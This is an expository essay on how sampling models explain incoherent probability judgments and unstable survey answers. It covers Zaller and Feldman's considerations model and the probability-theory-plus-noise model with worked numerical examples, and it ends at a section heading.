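# Sampling Models of Judgment: Can Incoherent Answers Come from a Coherent Mind?

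## Incoherent answers and the idea of a noisy readout

Sampling models of judgment are theories of how people answer questions for which they have no ready answer, such as how likely rain is or whether the government should spend more on schools. In these theories, a person builds the answer on the spot from a few items that come to mind, such as remembered days, imagined outcomes, or reasons for or against. A week later, other items might come to mind, and the answer would change. Psychologists and political scientists use the models to explain why people change their answers for no visible reason and why their stated probabilities break the rules of probability. Researchers now look for the same faults in language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, for example, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave an OpenAI model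 the probability questions that American participants had answered in an earlier experiment.

Suppose a researcher asks someone in Dublin how likely four kinds of weather are on a randomly chosen day. The person says 60% for rain, 30% for cold, 35% for "rain and cold" and 55% for "rain or cold", where "or" means at least one of the two. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the four cannot all belong to one probability distribution. If 30% of days are cold and 35% are both rainy and cold, then −5% of days must be cold without rain. The other two answers imply the same impossible figure, because "rain or cold" covers the rainy days plus the days that are cold without rain, and 55 − 60 is also −5.

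The person's answers do satisfy one rule of probability. For any events A and B, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B), because each side counts the overlap twice. Here both sides come to 90. A probabilistic identity is an expression, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), that must equal zero if the judgments obey the rules of probability. Judgments can satisfy one identity and still be incoherent, as these do.

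### Coherence, accuracy and repetition

A set of probability judgments is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, treat coherence as logical consistency extended from yes-or-no beliefs to degrees of belief. A single judgment such as "30% for cold" is neither coherent nor incoherent on its own. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) pointed out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that, outside games of chance and random sampling, probability theory seldom determines the probability of an event and only constrains how the probabilities of different events relate.

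Accuracy is agreement with the world, in this case with how often Dublin is cold or wet. Somebody who says 2% for rain, 2% for cold, 1% for both and 3% for either is coherent, but the estimates are far too low. Judgments that match the real frequencies exactly must also be coherent, because those frequencies obey the rules of probability.

When estimates are imperfect, the link between coherence and accuracy is looser. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked 82 members of an online panel and 186 experienced poker players to estimate how often various three-card combinations occur. They measured incoherence by how far the estimates for three mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes were from summing to one, and inaccuracy by how far estimates were from the true frequencies. They used different questions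 for the two measures so that one careless answer could not affect both. In both groups, more coherent people were also more accurate. Earlier studies of doctors and economists had found no clear link. Under the researchers' model, the link exists but is too weak to detect in some of those studies' designs.

Coherence also differs from giving the same answer twice. Our Dubliner could repeat the same four incoherent numbers every morning, while another person could change all four daily and still keep each day's set coherent. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people's probabilities for the same event shift between occasions even when they have learned nothing new, and that people choosing between two gambles of similar expected value reverse their choice on about a quarter of repeats.

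### Patterns in the disorder

If these departures were a shapeless mess there would be little to model. Several of them have a direction.

Conservatism is the tendency of stated probabilities to lie closer to one half than the underlying ones. In a given model, an underlying probability, written P(A) or θ, is the hidden value that produces a person's stated judgments of an event A. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers often compare answers with true frequencies instead. The poker players, for example, overestimated the frequency of the rarest combinations and underestimated that of the most common. This comparison is imperfect because a player might have wrong beliefs about cards.

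Subadditivity means that the judged probabilities of the parts sum to more than the judged probability of the whole. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a heart-attack patient to 52 physicians and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of discharge, survival for one to ten years, or survival for longer. The average judgments were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which sum to 164%. Because each physician judged only one outcome, no single doctor need have held all four views. When the researchers offered medical students only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages summed to 99%. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) describe a general pattern in which judgments sum to 100% for two complementary options but exceed it when there are more. The claim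 about two options is less certain than it once seemed, since Imannezhad and colleagues cite an election study in which people's judgments violated it even with the relevant questions in the same block.

A person commits the conjunction fallacy by judging "A and B" more probable than A or more probable than B. In the famous case, Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman, Linda, as outspoken, a philosophy graduate and concerned with social justice. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second was chosen by 85%, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The rate depends heavily on the problem. It fell to 56% when the researchers asked people which statement they would bet on. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, found the fallacy in 49%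 of judgments about pairs of ordinary Irish weather events such as "cloudy and cold", which involve no character sketch that could suggest the wrong answer.

In opinion surveys, too, the same respondent gives different answers to the same policy question in different interviews, and seemingly trivial changes to a questionnaire alter people's answers. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) took both as evidence about what opinions are. They proposed that most people are in conflict with themselves over most issues and answer from whatever ideas are most prominent in their minds at that moment. These inconsistencies don't break any rule of probability, but the idea that an answer depends on what happens to come to mind is the same.

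### From memory to answer

The models share a chain of steps. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, illustrate it with a visitor to a village fair who wonders about the chance of knocking a coconut off its stick with one throw.

1. There is a store of experience or an internal model of the situation. The visitor has memories of earlier throws and some intuitive physics of balls and coconuts.
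2. The visitor draws a few items from it, by recalling particular throws or by running imaginary ones.
3. The visitor reads each item, counting it as a hit or a miss.
4. A rule turns the readings into an answer. The obvious rule is the share of hits, but there are others.

The readout is the set of steps that turn an underlying probability or a stock of memories into a stated answer. Even a mind that contains the right distribution is usually said to need a readout because the brain can't access the distribution directly and can only draw samples from it. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption explicit. For example, a person may be able to imagine throw after throw, with outcomes in realistic proportions, without having those proportions stored anywhere.

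The main models differ in where in the chain the distortion enters. For Zaller and Feldman, it comes mostly from which ideas are sampled. In the probability-theory-plus-noise model (PT+N) of Costello and Watts, people sample fairly but sometimes misread an item, so that a remembered hit counts as a miss. In the Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, people read the items correctly but then move their answer toward the middle to allow for the small sample. As Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) explain in *The samplr package*, PT+N adjusts the samples as they come in, while the Bayesian sampler adjusts the estimate after the tally.

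### How a small sample misleads

Even with no misreading and the plainest rule, a small sample scatters the answers. Let the underlying probability of a cold day be θ = 0.3, and let the person recall five days, each independently cold with probability 0.3, and report the share that were cold. The number of cold days k in a sample of N then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(N − k)

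The fraction in front counts the orders in which k cold days can turn up among N. The rest is the probability of any one such order. For N = 5 the possible answers are these:

| Cold days recalled | Stated probability | Chance of this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17% |
| 1 | 20% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 60% | 13% |
| 4 | 80% | 3% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.2% |

The person never says 30%, although that is exactly the proportion in the store. The answers average 30%, with a standard deviation of √(θ(1 − θ)/N), or about 20 percentage points. This error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Zhu and colleagues cite Jacob Bernoulli's estimate that it takes more than 25,000 draws to be nearly certain of landing within two percentage points of the truth.

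Scatter alone is enough to produce incoherent answers from a perfectly coherent store. Suppose the store also holds a 20% probability for "rain and cold". People presumably recall a new sample of days for each question. With samples of five, the answer for "rain and cold" exceeds the answer for "cold" about 23% of the time, and with samples of 100, about 4% of the time. These violations could not occur if the person answered both questions from the same sample, because every rainy and cold day in it is also a cold day.

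Errors of this kind average to zero, so the mean of enough answers recovers the underlying 30%. Psychologists commonly write a response as R = f(S) + ε, where f(S) is a fixed function of the stimulus S and ε is random error with a mean of zero. Sanborn and colleagues argue that much of the randomness arises before the response stage, during the computation itself. One of their reasons is that errors added at the end should affect easy choices as well as hard ones, yet when one gamble was plainly better than the other, people contradicted themselves only about 2% and 5% of the time in two experiments.

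Randomness inside the chain can also shift the average answer. Suppose 30% of days were cold, and the person has a one in ten chance of misreading each remembered day, taking cold for mild or mild for cold. On average, they will correctly count 27% of all days as cold and wrongly add another 7% that were mild. The expected answer is therefore 34%, and averaging over more attempts won't bring it back to 30%. The error rate is the same for both kinds of day, but there are more mild days to misread. Costello and Watts based their argument on this effect, against the common view that noise could only scatter answers around the correct one.

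### What might lie beneath

So a set of incoherent answers is compatible with three quite different states of affairs.

If the source is coherent and the error is purely random, as with the five recalled days, then the rule violations seen in single answers should shrink toward zero as more repetitions are averaged.

Or the source may be coherent while the readout distorts its answers, as with the misread days. Averages will still break some rules, but in a pattern that follows from the distortion. Researchers who knew how the readout worked could work backwards from 34% to 30%. They could also look for combinations of questions in which the distortion cancels out, and check whether the rules hold there.

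Or there may be no coherent distribution behind the answers. A person might judge "cold" by one method and "rain and cold" by another, with nothing to keep the two judgments consistent. Averaging repeated answers would remove the scatter but leave an incoherence that no single readout could undo.

With enough repetitions, it is fairly easy in principle to separate random error from other causes of incoherence. It is harder to tell a distorting readout from an incoherent source, because both leave persistent incoherence, the violation that remains after random variation between repeated or reworded answers is removed. If the readout can differ freely from question to question, almost any set of average answers could come from some coherent distribution, so the claim that the source is coherent has no content. The claim becomes testable only when a single readout, with very few adjustable parameters,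 has to account for the answers to many questions.

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation assumes an incoherent source. They think people commonly judge probability by heuristics, simple strategies that substitute an easier assessment, such as how closely Linda resembles a typical feminist or how readily examples come to mind. Neither assessment takes account of whether one class includes another. Given a minute to list seven-letter words, students produced an average of 6.4 ending in "ing" but only 2.9 with "n" in the sixth place, although every word of the first kind is also of the second. Other groups, asked how many of each would appear in four pages of a novel, gave median estimates of 13.4 and 4.7. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that heuristics often give sensible answers, so a few judgments that obey the rules of probability do not count against their explanation. Costello and Watts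 argue that the telling evidence against it would be individual judgments that are all biased and yet combine as the rules require, because nothing would make the errors of separate heuristics cancel.

The word example is awkward for both camps. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the draw, because "ing" is a better cue for searching memory and so brings up more items. That explanation fits the chain. But a draw that favours one question over another distorts answers question by question, and a single readout cannot account for such distortion, even if nothing is wrong with the vocabulary in memory.

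## Survey answers as samples of considerations

The wording of a question can also influence what comes to mind in an opinion survey, where answers cannot be checked against true frequencies. Zaller and Feldman built their account around this influence. They wanted one simple model for two problems that had troubled survey researchers for decades.

### Two puzzles

People often change their answers between interviews. In January and June 1980, interviewers for the National Election Studies, an academic survey of the American public, asked the same people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, and whether the government should cut services to save money. Zaller and Feldman sorted the replies to each question into four categories, one for each side, one for the middle and one for "unsure". Only about half of the respondents fell into the same category both times,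 compared with the 30% or so expected by chance. Surveys that interviewed the same people three or more times suggest that nearly all such movement is random rather than a real change of mind.

Much of this instability goes beyond a move to a neighbouring point on the scale. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) compares people's answers to the services question in 1990 and 1992. On a seven-point scale, 22% chose the same point both times, 32% moved but kept roughly the same position, and 17% moved further. The rest had no opinion in at least one interview. Of those who took the most extreme position against services in 1990, 19% took it again in 1992 and 20% had crossed to the other side.

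Answers also depend on what the interviewer asked just before. In a Cold War experiment, interviewers asked half the sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37% said yes. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% of that half would admit the communist reporters.

The unstable answers had two leading explanations. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on an issue and choose almost at random to oblige the interviewer. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions. He thought people have stable attitudes but struggle to fit them to the wording of the questions.

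Zaller and Feldman thought both explanations were incomplete. Converse had come to accept that attitudes are "crystallized" to different degrees, but nobody could measure crystallization apart from the stability it was meant to explain. Measurement error made up half or more of the variance in typical answers, and nobody knew what it consisted of. Zaller and Feldman considered the term little more than another name for unexplained variance.

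### From reasons to an answer

Their alternative drew on long interviews about equality that Jennifer Hochschild, another political scientist, had conducted with 28 people. One of them, Vincent Sartori, thought the rich were mostly undeserving but was angry at welfare recipients who refuse to work. He understood the question of whether the government should guarantee incomes and had plenty to say about it, but he could not decide because he had reasons on both sides.

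A consideration is any reason that could move a person toward one side of an issue. For example, someone asked about defence spending might think of Pentagon waste. Three axioms describe how considerations lead to survey answers. The ambivalence axiom is that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. The accessibility axiom is that considerations come to mind at random, but those the person has thought about recently are more likely to do so. The response axiom is that people answer by averaging the considerations that have come to mind. Someone who rarely thinks about an issue and is hurrying through a survey may have only one consideration available, and that one determines the answer.

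Suppose 60% of a person's considerations favour a policy and the interviewer wants a yes or a no. If the person answers from one randomly drawn consideration, the chance of two yeses in two interviews is 0.6² and the chance of two noes is 0.4². The answers agree 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin. If the person instead draws five considerations and goes with the majority, the binomial formula gives a 68.3% chance of a yes in each interview, and the answers agree 57% of the time. A more one-sided person is far steadier:

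| Considerations in favour | Same answer twice, one draw | Same answer twice, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 57% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% |

So answers should change even when the person's store of considerations has not. They should also vary around a stable centre, since over many interviews the first person, drawing one consideration at a time, says yes 60% of the time. People with more conflicting considerations should give less stable answers.

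Politically aware people should give more stable answers, because more considerations come to their minds. The table suggests that this effect is modest for anyone with a nearly even mix. Someone with 60% of their considerations on one side would need about forty draws to be as stable as someone with 90% is with one draw.

An earlier question can change an answer by making some considerations easier to recall. Suppose it supplies one of the five considerations, and that one is opposing. The person at 60% now needs at least three of the remaining four to be favourable, so the chance of a yes drops from 68% to 48%. For the person at 90%, it drops only from 99% to 95%. Order effects should therefore appear mostly among ambivalent people. Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues that fit this prediction well. Earlier questions shifted answers only among people who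 had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important. The average shift in that group was 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending.

Zaller and Feldman list seventeen such deductions, but many concern findings that were already in the literature, and a model deserves less credit for accommodating known results than for predicting them. Some of the context effects also have a rival explanation. In *Decomposing Public Opinion*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) mention the argument that many of these effects arise because people learn something new rather than being reminded of something they already believed.

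### What people had in mind

To test this more directly, Zaller and Feldman needed to know what people were thinking as they answered. A 1987 pilot study for the NES let them ask. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May and spoke to 360 in a second round in June. They asked whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living or let people get ahead on their own, whether it should provide more or fewer services, and whether it should make a special effort to help Black Americans.

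A random half of the respondents got the retrospective form, in which they answered each question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. The other half got the stop-and-think form, in which they heard the question, said what came to mind about each of its main ideas, such as "letting each person get ahead on their own", and answered after the interviewer reread the question. Coders later marked which side of the issue, if any, each remark favoured. About three quarters of the remarks had a clear direction, and when two coders handled the same interview, they differed in 10% to 15% of cases.

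In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an early report on the pilot, Zaller and Feldman (1987) wrote that they had not known whether people would have much to say, but nearly everyone did. The stop-and-think group averaged 3.7 codable remarks per issue, and even the least informed people usually offered one or two. These results are hard to reconcile with the extreme version of Converse's thesis, that much of the public has no reaction to many issues.

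Many people voiced considerations on both sides. In the stop-and-think group, around 40% did so within a single interview and about two thirds over the two interviews. Roughly 75% showed some ambivalence on each issue, counting remarks such as "that's a tough question" as well. In the retrospective group, the figure was 36% to 48%. A lower figure makes sense because people were explaining an answer they had just given and had little reason to bring up the other side.

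The remarks also predicted the answers. In the stop-and-think group, the balance of a person's remarks correlated with the answer at about 0.40 within one interview, compared with about 0.70 in the retrospective group. Psychologists had previously found cases in which people's thoughts about a topic did not correlate with their judgments of it. They explained these cases by supposing that people form a judgment as information arrives, store it, and later recall it without the reasons. The 0.40 figure is more informative than the 0.70 because people who have already answered may pick remarks to justify themselves. The same doubt applies to the reasoning text that language models produce alongside their answers. Zaller and Feldman attributed most of the difference between the two correlations to coding errors, which were more common in the stop-and-think form, and accepted that the correlations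 alone could not prove that the thoughts caused the answers.

To test whether conflict makes answers unstable, they scored each person's remarks over both interviews. The score was the absolute difference between the numbers of liberal and conservative remarks, divided by the total number of liberal, conservative and ambivalent remarks. It runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for all remarks on the same side. In the retrospective group, people who scored 1 gave the same answer in both interviews 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those who scored 0 did so 50% to 59% of the time, although there were only seven to eleven such people per issue. In the stop-and-think group, the ranges were 73% to 88% for people who scored 1 and 54% to 63% for those who scored 0. The relationship between score and stability was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons and close to significant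 in the sixth.

These numbers are weaker support than they look, because the measure is partly circular. Someone who switches sides for any reason and then justifies each answer to the interviewer will produce mixed remarks. The stop-and-think form is less prone to this problem because respondents make their remarks before they answer, and its results are weaker.

When Zaller and Feldman scored the remarks from only one interview, the score barely predicted who would switch. If every remark were an independent draw from the same store, a mixed set in May should be a sign of a mixed store, and so of a likely switch in June. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once people see a question one way, they may be blocked from seeing it the other way. Their example is a teacher who wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government was too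 big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview.

If that is right, five considerations voiced in one interview carry much less information than five independent draws, and the right-hand column of the table above is too optimistic. The 1987 report leaned toward an even simpler view, in which a single dominant consideration usually decides the answer. The 1992 response axiom allows for one consideration or many.

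Making people think longer did not make their answers steadier. The model had predicted that it would, because people who normally answer from a small sample should draw a larger one when they think longer. But among the least politically aware, answers in May and June correlated less in the stop-and-think group than in the retrospective group: 0.45 against 0.68 on jobs, 0.43 against 0.56 on services and 0.53 against 0.79 on aid to Black Americans. Among the most aware, there was no consistent difference.

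A flaw in the design may account for some of this. Only the retrospective form offered an explicit "no interest" option, so 38% of its least aware respondents gave no opinion, against 4% in the other form. Those who remained probably had firmer views. Zaller and Feldman also point to experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson, in which people who explained the reasons for an attitude then reported it less reliably. Wilson's explanation is that asking for reasons brings up too many thoughts and too few feelings. A larger sample of considerations helps only if the extra ones represent the person's whole store, and asking for reasons may not produce such a sample.

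### Where considerations come from

The article takes people's store of considerations as given. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, his book of the same year, Zaller tried to explain how the store fills up by adding two axioms (worded in Magazinnik's 2020 lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*). According to the reception axiom, the more a person engages with an issue, the more likely they are to encounter and understand political messages about it. According to the resistance axiom, people resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Cueing messages supply this knowledge, for example by showing which party is behind an argument. *The RAS Model*, a paper that tests the theory, describes Zaller's main contribution as the idea that politically aware people are more selective about which arguments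 they accept.

In the receive-accept-sample (RAS) model, a person receives messages, accepts or rejects them, and later answers a survey question by sampling from what they accepted. A well-informed Republican rejects most Democratic arguments, so the considerations they store mostly favor the Republican side. A Republican who pays little attention hears fewer messages but accepts most of them, whichever side they come from, and ends up ambivalent.

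Aware people thus give stable answers both because more considerations come to mind and because those considerations agree. The second reason can matter much more. In the table, going from one draw to five raises agreement from 52% to 57%, while going from a 60% store to a 90% store raises it to 82% with a single draw.

Zaller offered his model as an approximation. In *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* (1992), the chapter that introduces the model, he wrote that nothing simple enough to test on ordinary survey data could fully describe how people process information.

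Twenty years later, Zaller still considered the core of the model sound but thought the book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains, which are mostly positions that people pick up from political leaders. Later research by Gabriel Lenz found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote. The book had also neglected opinions that leaders cannot easily shape, such as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Some of these do not show up in polls until events bring them out. John F. Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls at the time did not show such strong feelings.

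Zaller added that many voters, probably most, relate to politics through group loyalties, the state of the economy or a single issue they care about. Politicians also fit their messages to what they expect the public to want, so influence runs in both directions. These revisions limit what an interviewer can learn from a sample of considerations, because the reasons people can put into words may differ from those that decide how they vote.

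### A stable attitude behind the noise?

Achen's view has good evidence. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, and found that preferences looked much more stable. But averaging removes random noise whatever its origin, as Freeder, Lenz and Turney point out in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (2019). If each answer is a small sample from a store of considerations, an average of many answers is a larger sample. Both accounts also predict that a person's answers will vary around a stable centre, and Zaller and Feldman cite the findings of measurement-error researchers as support for their model.

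Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by comparing whose answers are unstable. Everyone hears the same question, so if vague wording were the cause, well-informed people's answers should be about as unstable as other people's. Achen found almost no difference between the groups. Later studies, which measured how informed people were with tests of factual knowledge, usually found a difference, though often a small one.

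Freeder and colleagues argue that stable opinions depend on knowing which positions belong to which party, and that these studies measured the wrong kind of knowledge. Using a panel survey, they averaged each person's answers to four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. The two averages correlated at 0.88 among people who had placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four issues in both interviews, and at 0.36 among those who had placed them correctly on none. Most other American and British panels showed a similar gap. The same person was also about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on one side of an issue when they knew where the parties or candidates stood on it. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues.

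This is good evidence that much of the instability comes from people's opinions rather than from the questions. It fits the receive-accept-sample model, because people who know the party positions should have stored considerations that favor one side. But it does not show that the others are sampling from mixed considerations, because their answers would be just as unstable if they had no opinion and were guessing, as Converse thought.

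*Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) tested the role of considerations more directly. People answered the same two-option question twice within one survey, with several other questions in between. The question was usually a choice between two profiles, such as fictional candidates. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, although nothing relevant could have happened in those few minutes. If a person gives one of the answers with probability p each time, the chance of a change is 2p(1 − p). If p were the same for everyone, it would have to be about 0.87 to produce the 23% rate.

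They reasoned that if answers are unstable because they depend on whichever considerations the previous question activated, asking the same lead-in question both times should make people more consistent. It made almost no difference to consistency, even though such lead-in questions did shift people's answers.

This is a problem for the view that changing context causes most instability, but less so for the sampling account as a whole, in which chance also affects what comes to mind. In the worked example, planting the same favourable consideration in both interviews raises the chance that the person at 60% gives the same answer twice from 57% to 71%, but planting the same opposing one lowers it to 50%. In a sample of people who lean different ways, these effects would partly cancel out.

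A second set of experiments raises a broader doubt about the need for a store of conflicting reasons. Jenke and King told people only that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country. People then voted for four offices. Anyone who simply wanted the candidate more likely to be better for them would choose A every time, but 45% mixed their votes. Across eight such experiments, an average of about half did so. Some of these people may have been hedging on purpose, which is different from changing one's mind at random. Still, people had hardly anything to recall, so the experiments make it plausible that part of the randomness enters between the belief and the answer. Jenke and King call this intrinsic human stochasticity and regard the sampling of considerations as one possible contributor.

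### Is the store coherent?

Whether people have a "true attitude" is partly a matter of definition. If the term means the long-run average of a person's answers, everybody has one, but that average depends on the wording of the question and on what came before it. The 37% and the 73% who would admit communist reporters came from two halves of the same sample, and no neutral order of questions exists that would show which figure is the real one. Achen's view holds in full only if a person's average stays the same when the context changes. Zaller and Feldman's view requires only that people have a store of considerations and that different questions draw on different parts of it. They allow that some people, such as political activists, have wholly consistent considerations on some issues and would give the same answer in any context.

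Zaller and Feldman also don't assume that a person's store of considerations is coherent. Coherence in the sense used for probability judgments hardly applies to it, because having 60% of one's considerations in favour of a policy is not the same as giving anything a probability of 60%. Opposing considerations do not contradict each other either. A person can support a woman's right to decide about a pregnancy and still be uncomfortable with abortion. Zaller and Feldman think that most people usually have no need to reconcile such reactions or even to notice that they conflict.

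Answers to different questions can conflict seriously. The political scientist V. O. Key reported in 1961 that a sizable share of American voters wanted both stronger welfare protection and lower taxes, even if the tax cuts meant postponing important things. If interviewers asked these people both questions a hundred times, their average answers could settle on support for both policies, and the government still could not easily deliver both.

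The proportions of cold and rainy days in a person's memory obey the rules of probability, just as real frequencies do. This is true even if the person miscounts the days, as models with a reading error assume. No comparable rules link someone's reasons for wanting better schools to their reasons for wanting lower taxes.

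## Counting memories with random reading errors

Costello and Watts built their model, PT+N, on such miscounting. Recalling days at random makes a person's answers vary, but *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases* points out that random samples are not inherently biased. Something else must pull judgments toward the middle of the scale, and in PT+N it is the chance of misreading each memory.

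### The model step by step

Suppose a person has 100 days in memory. Each day has a flag for every event that somebody might ask about. The flag for "thundery" is 1 if there was thunder that day and 0 if there was none. "Cold and rainy" and "cold or rainy" each have their own flag. To judge the probability of thunder, the person reads the thunder flag on every day, counts the ones and divides by 100. Each time, the person has a chance d of reading the flag as its opposite. This read-error rate is below one half and is the same for ones and zeros and for every kind of event.

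Suppose it thundered on 5 of the 100 days and d = 0.1. On average, the person reads 4.5 of the 5 thundery days correctly and mistakes 9.5 of the other 95 for thundery ones. The count averages 14, so an underlying probability of 0.05 produces an average judgment of 0.14.

For any event A, a stored day counts toward the total if it is an A and the person reads it correctly, or if it is not an A and the person misreads it. Adding the two chances gives

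average judgment of A = (1 − d)P(A) + d(1 − P(A)) = (1 − 2d)P(A) + d

With d = 0.1, the average judgment is 0.8P(A) + 0.1, which pulls probabilities toward 0.50. An event that is in none of the memories gets 0.10, and one that is in all of them gets 0.90. An underlying probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86, while 0.50 doesn't change.

As with the misread cold days, mistakes add more flags of the rarer kind than they remove, and the two effects balance only when half the flags are ones. The argument depends on the errors occurring in the reading of individual memories. A random error with a mean of zero added to the finished estimate would leave the average unchanged. A model that Costello published in 2009 had errors of that kind, and Costello and Watts acknowledge that it could not explain conservatism or subadditivity.

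In the 2014 version, the person reads every stored episode. In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018), the person reads a random sample of episodes instead. The sample size affects how much repeated judgments vary, but not their average.

In this account, people don't need to know any probability theory, because correct flags automatically satisfy its rules. Costello and Watts envision an unconscious, rapid and evolutionarily old process that produces the count without giving the person access to the reasons behind it.

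### Conservatism and subadditivity

Conservatism follows from the formula, and the effect should grow toward either end of the scale. Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, cite several studies with this pattern. After playing a video game, people overestimated the frequency of its rare events and underestimated the frequency of its common ones. Others made the same errors about causes of death and about the symbols in a sequence they had just seen.

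The pattern is not universal. Gallistel and colleagues had people draw coloured circles one at a time from a hidden box and keep updating their estimate of the share of one colour, knowing that someone might swap the box without telling them. The median estimates followed the true share with no systematic bias. Costello and Watts reply that this task involves a second judgment, whether the latest circles fit the current estimate, and that noise in this judgment pushes estimates away from the middle. With d = 0.1, a person who imagines drawing from a box with 12.5% red circles will count 20% of the imagined circles as red. A run of draws with 20% red therefore seems to fit an estimate of 12.5%, which is further from the middle. The two effects roughly cancel. This extension is reasonable, but it lets the model accommodate both biased and unbiased estimates, depending on how a researcher analyses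 the task.

Subadditivity arises, for example, with four mutually exclusive events that each have an underlying probability of 0.1. The average judgment of each is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.18, and the four judgments sum to 0.72. The probability that one of the four happens is 0.4, for which the average judgment is 0.42, or 0.30 less than the sum of the separate judgments.

In general, the judgments of n exclusive events sum on average to (1 − 2d)P(whole) + nd, because each judgment adds d. The single judgment of the whole averages (1 − 2d)P(whole) + d. The sum therefore exceeds the judgment of the whole by (n − 1)d on average, which grows with the number of parts.

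In the special case of an event and its complement, the underlying probabilities sum to 1, so the average judgments also sum to (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1. Noise raises the average judgment of the less likely event by as much as it lowers that of the other. If the probability of thunder is 0.05 and d = 0.1, the judgments average 0.14 for thunder and 0.86 for no thunder.

Costello and Watts see it as an advantage that their model uses one mechanism to explain both why judgments of two complementary events sum to 1 and why judgments of many parts sum to more than the judgment of the whole. They argue that in *Support Theory*, mentioning the parts of an event draws attention to them and raises the judgments, and that the theory needs an additional assumption to make two complementary judgments sum to 1. An older memory model, Minerva-DM, also explains the excess for many parts. In that model, people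 mistakenly count memories that merely resemble the event. This error can only raise a judgment, so the model cannot explain why complementary judgments sum to 1.

But complements may sum to 1 because of the answer format rather than memory. According to *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, asking people for a number from 0 to 100 amounts to asking them to divide the scale between two hypotheses. This draws their attention to the alternative and makes them more likely to weigh the evidence for both equally.

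The size of the excess is a harder test, and the model fails it in at least one case. When n exclusive events cover every possibility, the model predicts that the average judgments will sum to 1 + (n − 2)d. The physicians' averages for the four outcomes of a heart attack summed to 164%, which would require a misreading rate of d = 0.32. At that rate no average judgment could be below 32%, but the physicians' average for death in hospital was 14%. That average requires d to be at most 0.14, which limits the total to 128%, so random misreading at a single rate explains less than half of the excess.

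The model also doesn't explain why people's judgments depend on how an event is described. Zhu and colleagues mention that people give one probability that someone is a lawyer and a different one that the same person is "a tax, corporate, patent, or other type of lawyer". Both descriptions cover the same people, so the correct flags are identical and the average judgments should be too.

### Sums in which the error cancels

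The formula also implies that noisy judgments should obey probability theory on some questions. Suppose 30% of the days in memory are cold, 60% are rainy, 20% are both and 70% are at least one of the two. With d = 0.1, the average judgments are 0.34 for "cold", 0.58 for "rainy", 0.26 for "cold and rainy" and 0.66 for "cold or rainy". All four are wrong, but the first two add up to 0.92 and so do the last two, as probability theory requires.

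The cancellation does not depend on the numbers chosen. Each judgment contributes (1 − 2d) times its underlying probability, plus d. In P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), the underlying probabilities cancel because the store is coherent. The d's also cancel because two judgments are added and two are subtracted.

Other identities have more plus signs than minus signs. Every cold day is either rainy or not, so P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) must equal zero if the judgments are coherent. In the example, the average judgments are 0.26, 0.18 and 0.34, so the total is 0.10, which equals d. When an identity has two more plus signs than minus signs, the total is 2d. The judgments for "cold and not rainy", "rainy and not cold" and "cold and rainy" average 0.18, 0.42 and 0.26, and subtracting the 0.66 for "cold or rainy" leaves 0.20.

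So the model predicts that even when individual judgments are wrong, their errors will cancel in some sums and leave one or two equal units of error in others. Testing this prediction doesn't require estimating the true frequencies or what anyone has in memory.

### Two experiments with Irish weather

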